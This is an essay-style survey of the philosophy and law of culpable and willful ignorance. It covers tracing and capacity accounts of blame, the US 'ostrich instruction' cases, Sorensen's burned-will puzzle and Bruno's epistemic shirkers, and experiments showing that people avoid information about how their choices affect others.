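The view that blame depends only on the quality of a person's will has more trouble with how people came to have their attitudes. Miller imagines four people who all believe that some human beings are fit for slavery. The first grew up among egalitarians and deliberately cultivated his hatred. The second grew up in a society where nobody questioned slavery. The third was an egalitarian until somebody secretly altered his brain. The fourth came into existence a moment ago with the belief already in place. On this view, all four are equally to blame for the belief. That seems unfair to the last three, who had no reasonable chance to avoid it, and especially to the last two, who played no part in acquiring it.

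Harman also holds that moral ignorance never excuses, because anyone who knows the facts and still sees nothing wrong must care too little about what matters. Jan Willem Wieland and other philosophers deny that moral ignorance always shows a lack of concern. The father of 1952 might love his daughters as much as his sons and want the best for them, but be badly wrong about what that is. If so, anyone who holds this view should blame him less than a father who didn't care what became of them.

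### Is it enough that they could have known?

Rudy, who also publishes as Fernando Rudy-Hiller, replies to the sceptic differently. He thinks that people can be directly to blame for ignorance, even if they didn't decide to stay ignorant, if they should have known better and could have. By "could have", he means that they had the necessary abilities, such as remembering, noticing things and responding to moral reasons, and a fair opportunity to use them.

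The surgeon is a good case for this view. She should have checked the chart, and she was capable of remembering to. Rudy would assume that a normal adult has these abilities unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a neurological disease that had damaged her memory, a history of nearly always forgetting to check charts, or exhaustion after three twelve-hour shifts in a row. Without such evidence, she is to blame for not checking, and so for the transfusion, and we do not have to look for an earlier wrong that she committed knowingly.

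The philosopher George Sher describes a harder case. Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school, which has never taken long. This time she has to deal with a dispute about her children's behaviour, which takes hours. She forgets the dog, which she loves, and finds it unconscious when she gets back. She was able to remember it in the sense that she has a normal memory, so the view seems to imply that she is to blame. Many people would agree. But even a conscientious person's memory sometimes fails, and one can argue that Alessandra was just unlucky. Rudy has since argued that his kind of view need not blame people for every such slip.

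The case also shows how hard it is to say what someone could have done. It seems fair to say that Alessandra could have remembered the dog if she would have done so in nearly every similar situation, but not if she would nearly always have forgotten. But the answer depends on whether we count as similar only afternoons with a long dispute, or every afternoon on which she has collected the children.

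Miller combines parts of both replies. He thinks people are to blame only if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid the wrong, and that the amount of blame depends partly on how little they cared. That expectation is reasonable only if they were actually aware at some point, as Tamias was when he noticed the entries in his spreadsheets. This requirement excuses Alessandra and the man who has just come into existence, but it may also excuse the surgeon.

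The landlord is to blame on any of these accounts. He could have opened the envelope, he suspected what was in it, and he cared more about a year's rent than about finding out whether his tenants were safe. Step 3 of the main argument therefore holds under either of the main replies to the sceptic. The two replies differ on whether people are to blame when they simply forget or never had a chance to learn better.

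### Affected ignorance

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams disagrees with Rosen about people who grew up in societies that accepted slavery. Rosen thinks an ordinary slave-owner in ancient Sumer was not to blame, because nobody there had ever objected to slavery on principle. Moody-Adams argues that anyone who can negate a sentence can question their society's practices. She thinks people in such societies often show affected ignorance, which she defines as "choosing not to know what one can and should know".

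Neil Levy objects that an ancient Greek could no doubt say "a world without slavery is possible", but that this would not have given him a reason to take the idea seriously. This seems right, but a slave-owner had more to go on than the ability to say that sentence. By Rosen's own account, everybody agreed that it was bad to be a slave, and the owner could see this every day. It is uncertain how much thought he would have needed to get from there to the conclusion that nobody should own slaves.

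Moody-Adams's modern examples are easier to judge. A torturer calls one of her methods "the parrot's swing" to avoid thinking about the pain it causes. A banker insists on not knowing how her bank makes its profits, and a mother never asks how her son can afford his expensive presents. A university administrator refuses to investigate a harassment complaint.

Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, looks for what these people have in common. Each of them could and should have considered a truth which implies that somebody is acting wrongly, but did not, because knowing it would be inconvenient. The banker wants to go on making money, the administrator may be protecting her reputation, and the mother probably just loves her son and does not want to learn that he deals drugs.

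Wieland denies that willful ignorance requires a suspicion, so he disagrees with the philosopher Kevin Lynch and with the definition used here. He points out that shoppers who care about working conditions often suspect that a cheap T-shirt comes from a sweatshop, while shoppers who don't care may never think about it. If willful ignorance requires suspicion, only the shoppers who care can be guilty of it, even though the others could find the information just as easily. But we can keep the narrower definition and still hold the others responsible, because their ignorance may be culpable without being willful. Arpaly or Harman might say that their indifference makes it culpable.

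### How the law treats willful ignorance

Judges have had to settle similar questions because many criminal statutes apply only to people who act "knowingly". In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment in the boot. He said a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive it across the border. He had noticed the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him even if he did not know about the drugs, provided that he was ignorant only because he had consciously avoided learning the truth. They convicted him, and the federal appeals court upheld the verdict.

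American lawyers call this direction to a jury the "ostrich instruction". The legal scholar Glanville Williams wanted to limit the idea to cases where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew", as quoted in *The Ostrich Instruction*. Such a defendant suspects the truth and realises it is probable, but avoids confirming it so that he can deny knowing.

*United States v. Giovannetti* (1990) shows why the limits matter. Nicholas Janis rented a house to gamblers who ran an illegal business there, and a jury that had heard the ostrich instruction convicted him of helping them. Another federal appeals court reversed his conviction. Judge Richard Posner wrote that Janis had shown no curiosity about what his tenants were doing, but had done nothing to stop himself from finding out. The ostrich in the popular story actively avoids knowledge by burying its head. Posner feared that if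 juries didn't have to find such active avoidance, they would convict people for carelessness under laws that require knowledge.

Our landlord did more than Janis, since he received a report and put it in a drawer. If he had only failed to ask an electrician to look at the flickering lights, Posner's test would probably have protected him from a charge that required knowledge, though many of the philosophers above would still blame him.

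Judges disagree about when not knowing excuses someone. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful ignorance requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Simons (2022) criticizes the Court for glossing over real differences between earlier decisions. Under one of them, *United States v. Heredia*, prosecutors need not show deliberate avoidance. Simons also doubts that judges have examined whether legislators who wrote "knowingly" meant to include people who did not know.

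Convicting such people is usually justified by the equal culpability thesis, which holds that willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Alexander Sarch observes in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that courts often invoke this thesis but rarely examine it. The thesis is not obviously true. The father in Peels's example was less to blame for giving his daughter the chocolate than he would have been if he had known about the poison, and Miller suggests that the same may be true of Tamias.

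According to the *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch thinks the thesis is false as a general claim because some people have a justification or an excuse for staying ignorant. Suppose a smuggler threatens to hurt a driver's family if the driver looks in the boot. The driver's ignorance is willful, but he is hardly as bad as a professional courier who knows what he is carrying. Sarch therefore accepts only a restricted version of the thesis. As Webster summarises it in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one, other things being equal, if they are culpable enough for breaching a duty to inform themselves reasonably.

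*Knowledge by Any Other Name* divides this account into two stages. At the first, a person foresees that something they plan to do may involve, say, carrying drugs. They know they could find out without undue harm, and they wrongly decide not to. At the second, they go ahead anyway, which is reckless. Suppose two drivers each suspect that there are drugs in their car. One has no way to check, and the other could check by lifting a panel but doesn't. Both are reckless if they drive, but only the second has also breached the duty to find out. Sarch argues that this additional wrong makes up for the difference in culpability between recklessness and knowledge.

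Sarch can therefore agree with Peels that suspicion alone is not as bad as knowledge. It is harder to show that recklessness and a failure to investigate are together exactly as blameworthy as knowledge, since there is no way to measure blame that precisely. Sarch allows that sometimes they are not, because he requires that the person be culpable enough for failing to investigate.

Sarch has also proposed extending the law to some people who make no deliberate effort to stay ignorant. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017) argues that lawyers and accountants have an incentive not to learn about their clients' fraud, and that the existing doctrine misses people who recklessly let their ignorance continue. Such a rule might have covered Janis if he realised that his tenants could be breaking the law.

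Sarch's duty, however, applies only to people who realise that something they intend to do may be harmful or illegal, so Jewell would not have needed to search the car if he had turned down the job. The landlord has a similar moral duty because he goes on letting the flats. A neighbour who suspects that the wiring is bad, but has nothing to do with the building, has no such duty. If she is wrong to stay ignorant, it must be because she has a duty to help the tenants, since she is not putting them at risk.

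## Can someone escape a duty by making sure never to learn of it?

The landlord put the electrician's report in a drawer, where he could have read it at any time. Even if he had burned it, he could have asked the electrician for a copy. But people can sometimes destroy the only means of finding out what they ought to do. If nobody can have a duty that they cannot know about, people can escape a duty this way, and Step 4 of the argument, that staying ignorant does not remove responsibility, needs an exception.

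According to a principle philosophers call Access, an act is obligatory only if the agent can know that it is obligatory. The agent need not actually know, so Access does not exempt the landlord, who could have learned of the duty by opening an envelope.

### Two buttons and a burned will

In *Unknowable Obligations*, Roy Sorensen (1995) imagines a person facing two buttons. One will destroy the city of Greensboro and the other will save it. Doing nothing also destroys it, and she cannot find out which button is which. Sorensen thinks she ought to push the button that saves the city, but he then asks whether she has an obligation to push it.

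Ted Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, explains why someone might deny that we can have obligations we cannot know about. If a person has no way of knowing which of two buttons she ought to push, and she pushes the wrong one, her ignorance seems to be a good excuse. But if she has a good excuse, she does not seem to have done wrong, and if she has not done wrong, she had no obligation to push the other button.

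One reply is that the excuse protects her only from blame. Sider points out that this reply relies on a second principle, Access for blameworthiness, on which people deserve blame for what they do only if they were able to know that they would deserve it. He thinks something like this principle is true, but he is less sure about Access itself, because he is unsure whether every wrong act is blameworthy.

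According to Step 1 of the main argument, a threat gives people who could help a reason to do so, whether or not they know of it. Someone who accepts Access can agree that the danger to Greensboro is a reason to push the right button, but must deny that anyone has a duty to push it when nobody can tell which button it is. Someone who accepts only the principle about blame can say that the duty exists even then.

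Access also raises a difficulty for moral theories on which right and wrong depend on an act's distant effects. If nobody can know what effects an act will have in two hundred years, Access may imply that nobody has the obligations that depend on them. Sider does not mind this, since he expects anyone drawn to Access to prefer a theory on which right and wrong depend on things such as the agent's motives and beliefs. He adds that people can sometimes know that an act is obligatory without knowing what makes it so, for example because a reliable authority told them.

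Sorensen's most troubling objection is that Access would let people get rid of their duties. Suppose an heir worries that her parents' will requires her to give some of her inheritance to charity. She holds the only copy, and nothing else would oblige her to give. If she burns it unread, she can never know that she ought to donate, so according to Access she has no such obligation and may keep everything. "Simple incuriosity would considerably narrow one's obligations," Sorensen writes, in a passage that *Access and Unknowable Obligations* quotes.

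But an heir could not escape her duty under Access merely by leaving the will unread on a shelf. She could still take it down and read it, so she would keep the duty unless she destroyed the will.

### What Sider's reply saves

Suppose the heir burns the will on Tuesday, and it left £10,000 to a hospice. Sider accepts that on Wednesday she has no obligation to give the hospice anything. But she could have read the will on Monday, so under Access she could have had an obligation to give the money then. She could also have had an obligation not to burn the will, because she could have known that burning it was wrong. She therefore did wrong on Tuesday, and Sider thinks this is enough to explain why we feel she behaved badly.

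The hospice's manager might not be satisfied with this account, because it implies that the heir wrongs nobody on Wednesday by keeping money she ought to have given away on Monday. But people who do wrong usually owe amends. The heir knows on Wednesday that she burned a document which might have required her to give money away, so she can know that she may owe amends, and perhaps she should give some of the money to charity for that reason. Sider rules this out by stipulating that the will is the only possible source of a duty to donate, which would seldom be true in real life.

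Sider considers changing Access so that an obligation need only be knowable at some time. The first heir would then still have her duty on Wednesday, because she could have learned of it on Monday. He advises against the change because of another heir, who innocently decides to read the will the next day but loses it in an accident that night. She too could have learned of the bequest earlier, so under the revised principle she would have to pay it without knowing the amount or which hospice to pay.

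The principle about blame explains Wednesday more simply. Daniele Bruno's *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (2024) applies the usual epistemic condition on blame to knowledge of the obligation itself. The heir may then still owe the hospice £10,000, even though she is no longer in a position to know it. Bruno leaves open whether such a person has no obligation, or has one but is excused for not meeting it.

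The condition requires only reasonable effort, because information can be easy to get and still cost too much. Suppose a stranger has a document showing that your best friend is depressed and needs your help, but will only trade it for everything you own. You could learn the truth by accepting, but nobody could reasonably blame you for refusing.

### Closing one loophole opens another

Both accounts of the heir depend on her being at fault on Tuesday. This is easy to show when a person already knows the duty they are trying to escape. Bruno describes Leroy, who has promised to go to a party, does not want to go, and takes a pill that makes him forget the promise. He knew about the promise when he swallowed the pill, so we can trace the blame for his absence back to that moment. It is harder to find the fault of someone who acts before learning of any duty. Sorensen thought that the attempt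 leads to an infinite regress:

1. The heir's duty to donate binds her only if she can know of it. She burns the will, so she cannot.
2. To condemn the burning, we need another duty, not to make the duty to donate unknowable. Jan Willem Wieland calls this duty Block.
3. Block is a duty too, so it binds her only if she can know of it. Suppose she has made sure that she cannot, perhaps by avoiding everyone who might have told her.
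4. To condemn that, we need a duty not to make Block unknowable, which Wieland calls SuperBlock.
5. SuperBlock binds her only if she can know of it, so she can evade it in the same way, and we need yet another duty.

The same problem arises if we replace "binds her" with "can be a ground for blaming her". Wieland's *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* compares it to one that the Roman poet Juvenal raised about a husband who hires guards to watch his wife. If the guards are unreliable too, he needs more guards to watch them.

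Wieland shows that one can draw two conclusions from the regress. The stronger is that Access is false, because it would give everyone infinitely many duties and require that they be able to know them all. The weaker is that Access may be true, but duties such as Block can never solve the problem the shirker poses for it, because the same problem must first be solved for each of those duties.

The bolder conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody could know so many duties. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* argues that these duties require nothing new, because each is only a duty not to hide the one before it. An heir who keeps the will in a safe and reads it on Sunday fulfills them all, even though she would struggle to list more than one or two.

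Sider answers each case separately and concludes that none of them refutes Access. In the original story, the heir does nothing to stop herself from knowing that she should not burn the will, so burning it is wrong. In a new story where she has hidden this from herself, hiding it was wrong. Sider also has no idea what a case at the tenth level would look like.

Sorensen responds that such remote duties could not explain why the shirker seems to have done something seriously wrong. Most people are indignant about the burned will, but it is hard to be indignant about a breach of the duty not to hide the duty not to hide a duty. Wieland also thinks that a person might evade every level at once by avoiding moral philosophy altogether. This seems unlikely to work in practice, because most people know not to burn wills without studying moral philosophy. But Bruno argues that the regress would matter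 even if nobody could carry it out, since its mere possibility would suggest that something is wrong with the principles that allow it.

Sorensen concludes that people have many duties they cannot know about. On his view, as Bruno reports it, there are only indirect reasons not to blame someone who innocently breaks such a duty, for example that blaming her would have worse consequences. This view makes it easy to condemn the heir. But it also makes the excuse of the person who pushes the wrong button depend partly on the effects of blaming her, whereas most people would think she has done nothing to deserve blame.

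### A duty that covers itself

Wieland (2015) tried to stop the regress without giving up Access. He used an example about shoes made with child labour, and proposed that a shopper has two duties:

- O1: to refrain from buying the shoes.
- O2: to refrain from making or keeping O1 or O2 unknowable.

O2 serves the same purpose as Block, because it forbids the shopper to hide O1 from himself. It also forbids him to hide O2 itself, so it serves the same purpose as SuperBlock and every duty above it.

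Wieland justifies O2 on the grounds that it solves the problem. He compares himself to a judge who has made a law against shirking and wants to apply it to a shirker. The shirker might protest that nobody has convinced him the law is good. Wieland answers that the shirker only has to be in a position to know that he must comply, not why.

Bruno has two objections to this. First, the fact that a duty is needed to solve a philosophical problem does not show that anybody has it, because philosophers cannot create moral duties the way legislators pass laws. Second, even if O2 is justified, Access requires that the shirker be able to know of it. Most shirkers never meet a judge or an ethicist who could tell them about O2, and Bruno doubts that many people, even philosophers, would think of it unless they had followed this debate.

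A stronger duty to learn all of one's duties, including this one, would not help. It would demand far too much, and Sorensen joked that it would amount to "mandatory ethics courses" for everyone. Bruno adds that this duty would undermine the principle it was meant to protect, because its purpose is to find fault with people who are not yet in a position to know of the duty.

*Access and Unknowable Obligations* also objects to O2, because one cannot explain why somebody has a duty by pointing out that the duty itself says so. But it defends the plainer idea that anyone who understands what an obligation is already understands that they must not hide their obligations from themselves. This is quite plausible, since a man who shreds his bills so that he can't be sure what he owes presumably realises that this is a way of not paying. Bruno agrees that many shirkers know enough for Block to apply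 to them, but he wants an explanation that also covers a shirker who doesn't.

### Why Terry stopped following the singer

People do avoid information for this sort of reason. Bruno takes his examples from the legal scholar William Simon's account of Watergate, the scandal that began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972. Gordon Liddy, who was planning the burglary, asked President Nixon's re-election committee for $83,000. Its treasurer, Hugh Sloan, asked the campaign's finance chairman, Maurice Stans, what the money was for. "I do not want to know and you do not want to know," Stans replied. After the burglary, one of Liddy's accomplices called Charles Colson, an adviser to the president, who kept insisting that he knew nothing about Watergate and wanted to keep it that way. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, was asked much later about secret contributions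 from the Greek dictatorship. He said if anyone proposed such a thing, he would insist on not being told, because the information was "dynamite".

These men were probably worried about courts and voters rather than moral blame, so Bruno invents a purer case, which he calls UNSUBSCRIBE. Terry follows a pop singer on social media who has begun to post about moral causes. He is comfortable with the way he lives and would rather not find out how much of it is wrong, so he stops following her, although he is sorry to miss her other news. He hopes to avoid both a bad conscience and blame for what he does later. The next day, the singer posts that a certain brand of trainers is made with child labour. A week later, Terry buys a pair. By then, we can suppose, the company has removed every trace of the story from the internet, so he has no reasonable way to find out.

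Terry is an epistemic shirker, someone who avoids learning of a possible duty so that he won't be blamed for failing it. To show that he is to blame for buying the trainers, we have to find something he did wrong before he bought them that he could have known was wrong at the time.

### What a shirker must already suspect

According to Bruno, Terry's fault lies in his reason for unsubscribing. Terry may never have thought about trainers, but he must have considered that the singer's posts might show him that something he does is wrong, because that is why he stopped reading them. In Peels's terms, his ignorance of this possibility is therefore neither deep nor disbelieving. At best he has suspended judgement or is what Peels calls undecidedly ignorant, like someone who starts to consider a question but gets distracted before forming a view.

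Bruno then argues that ignorance of this kind does not usually excuse people who take serious risks with it. On New Year's Eve in Berlin, some people throw lit fireworks into the entrances of underground stations for fun. They don't know whether anybody is on the stairs, so they should not throw the firework unless they have made sure that the stairs are empty. Terry likewise does not know that he will do wrong if he unsubscribes, but he knows that he might, and he can avoid the risk by staying subscribed. Unsubscribing is therefore reckless, and we can trace blame for the trainers to this earlier fault.

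This stops the regress because the duty Terry breaks is the ordinary duty not to run serious risks of doing wrong. He might try to shirk that duty too, by making sure he never learns whether such risks matter. But he would have a motive to do this only if he already suspected that they do, and then he would again be knowingly taking a risk. The same would be true at every higher level. Nobody needs to have heard of Block, let alone O2, because a person who shirks a duty always has a suspicion, which is enough to make the shirking reckless.

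Bruno's answer also helps Sider, who assumed that the heir could know she ought not to burn the will but did not explain how. The heir burned the will because of what it might say, so she knew she might be destroying a bequest and could work out from this that she ought to read it first.

One might object that the man with the firework knows he risks injuring somebody, whereas Terry has no idea which duty he might breach. Bruno replies with the example of a pill that gives two hours of pleasure but also makes the person who takes it do one of three things, with equal probability: break a promise, punch a stranger in the face or shout a racist slur. Nobody can tell in advance which it will be, but this is no excuse for taking the pill.

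But the pill is certain to cause some wrong, while Terry's decision only might. The pill example shows that he can be reckless without knowing which duty is at stake, but not how likely a breach has to be. Terry presumably thinks it fairly likely, since people don't usually give up a favourite singer to avoid news they don't expect. The case would be harder if he had only a faint suspicion, or if he expected to learn of nothing worse than a trivial fault.

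Bruno also considers whether Terry's own interests might justify him. If giving up the trainers would be such a burden that Terry was not really required to do it, then he had no duty to shirk. And he cannot claim that unsubscribing saved him trouble at the time, because it took a little effort and meant missing news he enjoyed. Some shirkers do save themselves trouble, as the landlord did by leaving the envelope shut, but he saved so little that his tenants' safety plainly mattered more.

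Another objection comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks good people care about particular things, such as relieving suffering or keeping a promise, and not about doing "the right thing" whatever it turns out to be. Terry does not know what the singer will post, so it may seem that only this abstract concern could have kept him reading. Bruno replies that philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with such a concern. Terry could also have imagined some things she might post about, such as cruelty to animals or sweatshops, and cared about those.

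Bruno allows that we might have to excuse Terry if it had truly never occurred to him that risking wrongdoing was wrong, or if he firmly believed that it wasn't. But such a person would think it wrong to murder someone and see nothing wrong with taking a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Bruno thinks he would be so unlike ordinary people that blame might not apply to him at all.

Bruno blames Terry for unsubscribing, and relies on tracing to blame Terry for buying the trainers too. If Holly Smith's doubts about tracing are sound, Terry is to blame only for unsubscribing.

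### Three people buy the same trainers

Suppose two other people buy the trainers on the same day as Terry. One could have seen the story when it came out, but he never follows the news because it bores him, and it has never occurred to him that the news might be relevant to what he buys. The other has just arrived from a remote village with no internet, where nobody she knew had ever asked who makes shoes. The company has since removed the story, so none of the three can find out about the child labour before paying.

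Only Terry is guilty by Bruno's argument. The woman from the village did nothing to keep herself ignorant and suspected nothing. The bored man had every opportunity to learn, but he wasn't avoiding the news to escape a possible duty, so he did not knowingly take a moral risk. He resembles Bruno's character Tammy, who skips the evening news to keep her mind clear before an exam. Tammy chooses not to know what is in the broadcast, but Bruno thinks she is innocent as long as she has no idea that it might matter morally.

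Bruno imagines a case between Terry's and Tammy's, in which someone reluctantly unsubscribes from the singer's posts because they distract him from his work. Bruno thinks this person may have at least a partial excuse, depending on the details.

The bored man may still be to blame, either because he had a duty to take more interest in the news or because he showed the kind of indifference that Arpaly and Harman condemn. Wieland later explored a similar account of blame in *Responsibility for strategic ignorance*. But the bored man would be a shirker like Sorensen's heir only if he had picked up the trainers, wondered why they were so cheap, and decided not to ask the shop assistant in case she knew.

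## Do people choose ignorance to avoid duties, and how are they judged for it?

Some people avoid information to escape a duty or the blame for failing in one, as the Watergate officials did when they did not want to know where the money was going. It is hard to tell from such stories how common this is, because people who do it well leave little trace. Economists have therefore studied it with a game in which players can learn the truth for free.

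### Six dollars or five

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, put people in pairs and let one of each pair, the "dictator", choose how much both would earn. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gave them $5 each. They played once and never learned whom they had played with. Even so, 74 per cent of dictators chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more.

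Other dictators played a version in which they still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the recipient would earn. There were two possibilities, each with a 50 per cent chance:

| Dictator's choice | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

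Dictators could click a button to find out for free which column applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 per cent did not click, and 86 per cent of those took A. When the two players' interests conflicted, 37 per cent of all dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the first version.

A dictator who has not clicked the button has little reason to choose B, because A pays the dictator a dollar more and the recipient can expect $3 from either option. If these dictators did something wrong, it was not clicking, just as the doctor in Holly Smith's example went wrong by not reading his medical journal. A dictator who clicks and then chooses fairly earns $5.50 on average and always leaves the recipient with $5. One who takes A without looking earns $6 and leaves the recipient with $3 on average, which is 50 cents more for the dictator and $2 less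 for the recipient.

But a dictator could also click, learn that A would leave the recipient with $1, and take the $6 anyway. So clicking never cost anybody money, and a dictator who cared about the recipient had a good reason to do it. Spiekermann concludes that concern for how the money is divided cannot by itself explain the results. Dana and colleagues think many of the people who chose fairly in the first version did so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

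Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest a kinder explanation: some people may think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. If so, they are not hypocrites, because they follow the same rule in both versions. But a dictator who believes this and doesn't press the button still keeps a rule he accepts from applying to him, much as Sorensen's heir did when she burned the will.

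People can also adjust their beliefs about what fairness requires. In an experiment by James Konow that Spiekermann describes, everyone stuffed ten envelopes, but the experimenters credited dictators with more money per envelope and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. When the dictators divided the joint earnings, they kept 59 per cent on average. They then divided money between two strangers who had been credited at the same unequal rates, and still favoured the one with the higher rate, though they had nothing to gain. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. Some dictators seem to have talked themselves into believing that the person with the higher rate deserved more, like Rosen's man who persuades himself that his lie is too small to matter.

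### Excuse or inattention?

A dictator may fail to press the button that reveals the recipient's payoffs because he is lazy, in a hurry or not paying attention. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tried to rule this out by replacing the button with two marked folders, one that revealed the payoffs and one that did not. Each dictator had to open one of them, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. When the players' interests conflicted, the share of fair choices still fell from 78 per cent among dictators who knew the payoffs to 22 per cent among those who could avoid knowing. Of all the dictators who could avoid knowing, 53 per cent chose ignorance. One recipient guessed that dictators wanted "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

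Only 27 of the 54 students in this experiment were dictators, so the exact percentages mean little. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of many such experiments, covering 56 comparisons, 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. In it, 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. When participants could avoid this information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided it. This drop is much smaller than in the original experiment, but still large given that participants could get the information with a click.

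Vu and colleagues think their results fit the idea that people use ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly and still think well of themselves. But the analysis could not rule out inattention, as the website Big Think notes. Someone who skips past the button without taking in what it does has not chosen to stay ignorant, and is more like the surgeon who forgot to check the chart than like Terry, who stopped following the singer.

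Comparing people who chose to look with people whom the experimenters told can help separate the two explanations. If selfish people avoid the information, those who look should be more generous than average, whereas if people miss the button at random, they should be about as generous as anyone else. In the original experiment, 75 per cent of the dictators who looked and found a conflict chose fairly, almost the same as the 74 per cent of those who had been told from the start. In Larson and Capra's experiment, only 40 per cent of those who looked and found a conflict chose fairly. These figures don't support the excuse explanation, but the groups are too small to provide strong evidence against it.

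Other experiments better support the idea that people choose ignorance as an excuse for selfishness. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money, which is hard to explain by laziness. People also readily click the button to reveal the information in versions where ignorance wouldn't excuse selfishness. If those who stay ignorant had just failed to notice the button, people should have missed it in these versions too.

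In 14 of the studies that Vu's team had used, Grossman and Hua found that 45 per cent of participants (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. Some of this variation makes sense, because more people avoid information when it costs more to get, when fairness would cost them more, or when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Other differences are harder to explain. In Grossman's 2014 experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant if they had to choose between looking and not looking, and fewer still if they would see the information unless they declined it. A 2025 experiment by Grossman and others found much less ignorance when participants decided whether to look on one screen and how to divide the money on another, although separate screens had made almost no difference in Grossman's earlier work. Hua found that asking people to predict what others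 would do made them much less likely to stay ignorant, and nobody is sure why.

Results this sensitive to screen layout suggest that some participants counted as willfully ignorant were just not paying much attention. The 40 per cent figure therefore probably overestimates how many people in these experiments were looking for an excuse, though some probably were. Grossman and Hua also mention a few people with the opposite motive, who avoided learning the payoffs to commit themselves to being generous. Such cases are rare, and small changes to the experiment often make them disappear.

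### How much blame does chosen ignorance attract?

In 2018, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. Facebook claimed that it had been unaware, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the company should have known. But Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "what happened here was in effect willful blindness".

Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, tested whether most people judge as Blumenthal did. Their 201 participants read stories about chief executives deciding whether to launch a product. In one, Taylor's company has developed a profitable fertilizer containing an enzyme that might kill wildlife. A new study shows that it does, and Taylor reads a report summarising the research. The story then continues in one of four ways:

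- The report leaves the study out, so Taylor does not learn of the danger.
- The report mentions the study but not its findings, and Taylor decides not to look them up.
- The report gives the findings, so Taylor knows.
- The report mentions the study but not its findings, and Taylor looks them up.

In every version, Taylor approves the fertilizer, and it harms several wildlife populations. Participants rated Taylor's responsibility for the harm from 0 to 10. The published estimates imply an average of about 6.2 when the report left the study out, 7.9 when Taylor chose not to look, and 9.4 when Taylor knew, regardless of how Taylor found out.

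People therefore treat chosen ignorance as a partial excuse, but a weaker one than unchosen ignorance, which is roughly Peels's view. The result seems to count against Smith's suggestion that two people who act in ignorance may be equally to blame for the harm, however they came to be ignorant. But participants had no separate question about whether Taylor was wrong not to look up the study, so some may have used the question about the wildlife to blame Taylor for that.

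The 6.2 rating is surprisingly high for an executive who read the report, which contained no warning. Perhaps participants thought Taylor should have waited for better evidence on an unfamiliar enzyme. Some may also have taken "responsible" to mean causing the harm or being in charge, rather than deserving blame.

Participants also thought that the Taylor who chose not to look had considered harm more likely. This could explain the higher rating, since they would then be blaming Taylor for suspecting harm. So in a second experiment, with 395 people, Kirfel and colleagues told some participants that the ignorant executives put the chance of harm at 20 per cent, and told others 50 per cent. The gap between chosen and unchosen ignorance shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9.

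It shrank mainly because people now judged the other ignorant executive more harshly, at about 7.6 instead of 6.2. This comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it fits Bruno's argument about recklessness. An executive who launches a product despite a 20 per cent chance of killing wildlife has taken a serious risk, whether or not there was a study to look up. Oddly, participants did not hold executives who put the chance at 50 per cent more responsible than those who put it at 20.

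The second experiment suggested that some of the gap remained because participants thought the executive who had chosen not to look would have been more likely to launch the product even after learning of the harm. The third experiment, with 194 people, removed this guesswork by specifying what each executive would have done. For example, Charlie is deciding whether to sell a sunscreen that may destroy coral reefs. In one version, Charlie would cancel the launch on learning that it does, and in the other, Charlie would go ahead anyway.

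People held executives who would have gone ahead anyway more responsible than those who would have cancelled, by a little over a point on average. Whether the ignorance was chosen made less difference for the executives who would have gone ahead, by about 0.6 points. But even when people were told what the executive believed and would have done, they still thought it somewhat worse to have chosen not to know.

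### What observers read into it

*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) combines these findings with other research and proposes that people who see someone avoid information draw three kinds of conclusion about that person, each of which can increase blame.

First, if Taylor won't look at a study, people assume that Taylor already has some idea of what is in it. Even children judge that somebody who turns down an easy chance to learn something must know it already. Observers do not need to think that the suspicion was precise. In research by Lara Kirfel and Ivar Hannikainen, it was enough that the person suspected involvement in some crime, and Kirfel and colleagues note that it made no difference whether the suspicion was reasonable. Many philosophers would be less harsh, since a person with an absurd suspicion may have no good reason to investigate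 it.

Observers also draw conclusions about what the person would have done with the information. Looking something up makes sense only if the answer could change one's decision, so observers may infer that someone who did not look had already decided to go ahead. They have less reason to infer this if the information was expensive or hard to get, and Katarina Kovacevic and others found that people blame willfully ignorant agents less when finding out would have cost them a lot.

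The game with the hidden payoffs suggests that this inference is often wrong. About three-quarters of dictators chose fairly when they had to know the payoffs, and that share fell by half when they could avoid knowing. If the two groups were otherwise alike, many of those who took the $6 would have chosen fairly had they known. Some may have left the button unpressed for that reason. The landlord may likewise have left the electrician's report in its envelope because he knew he could not read about dangerous wiring and do nothing.

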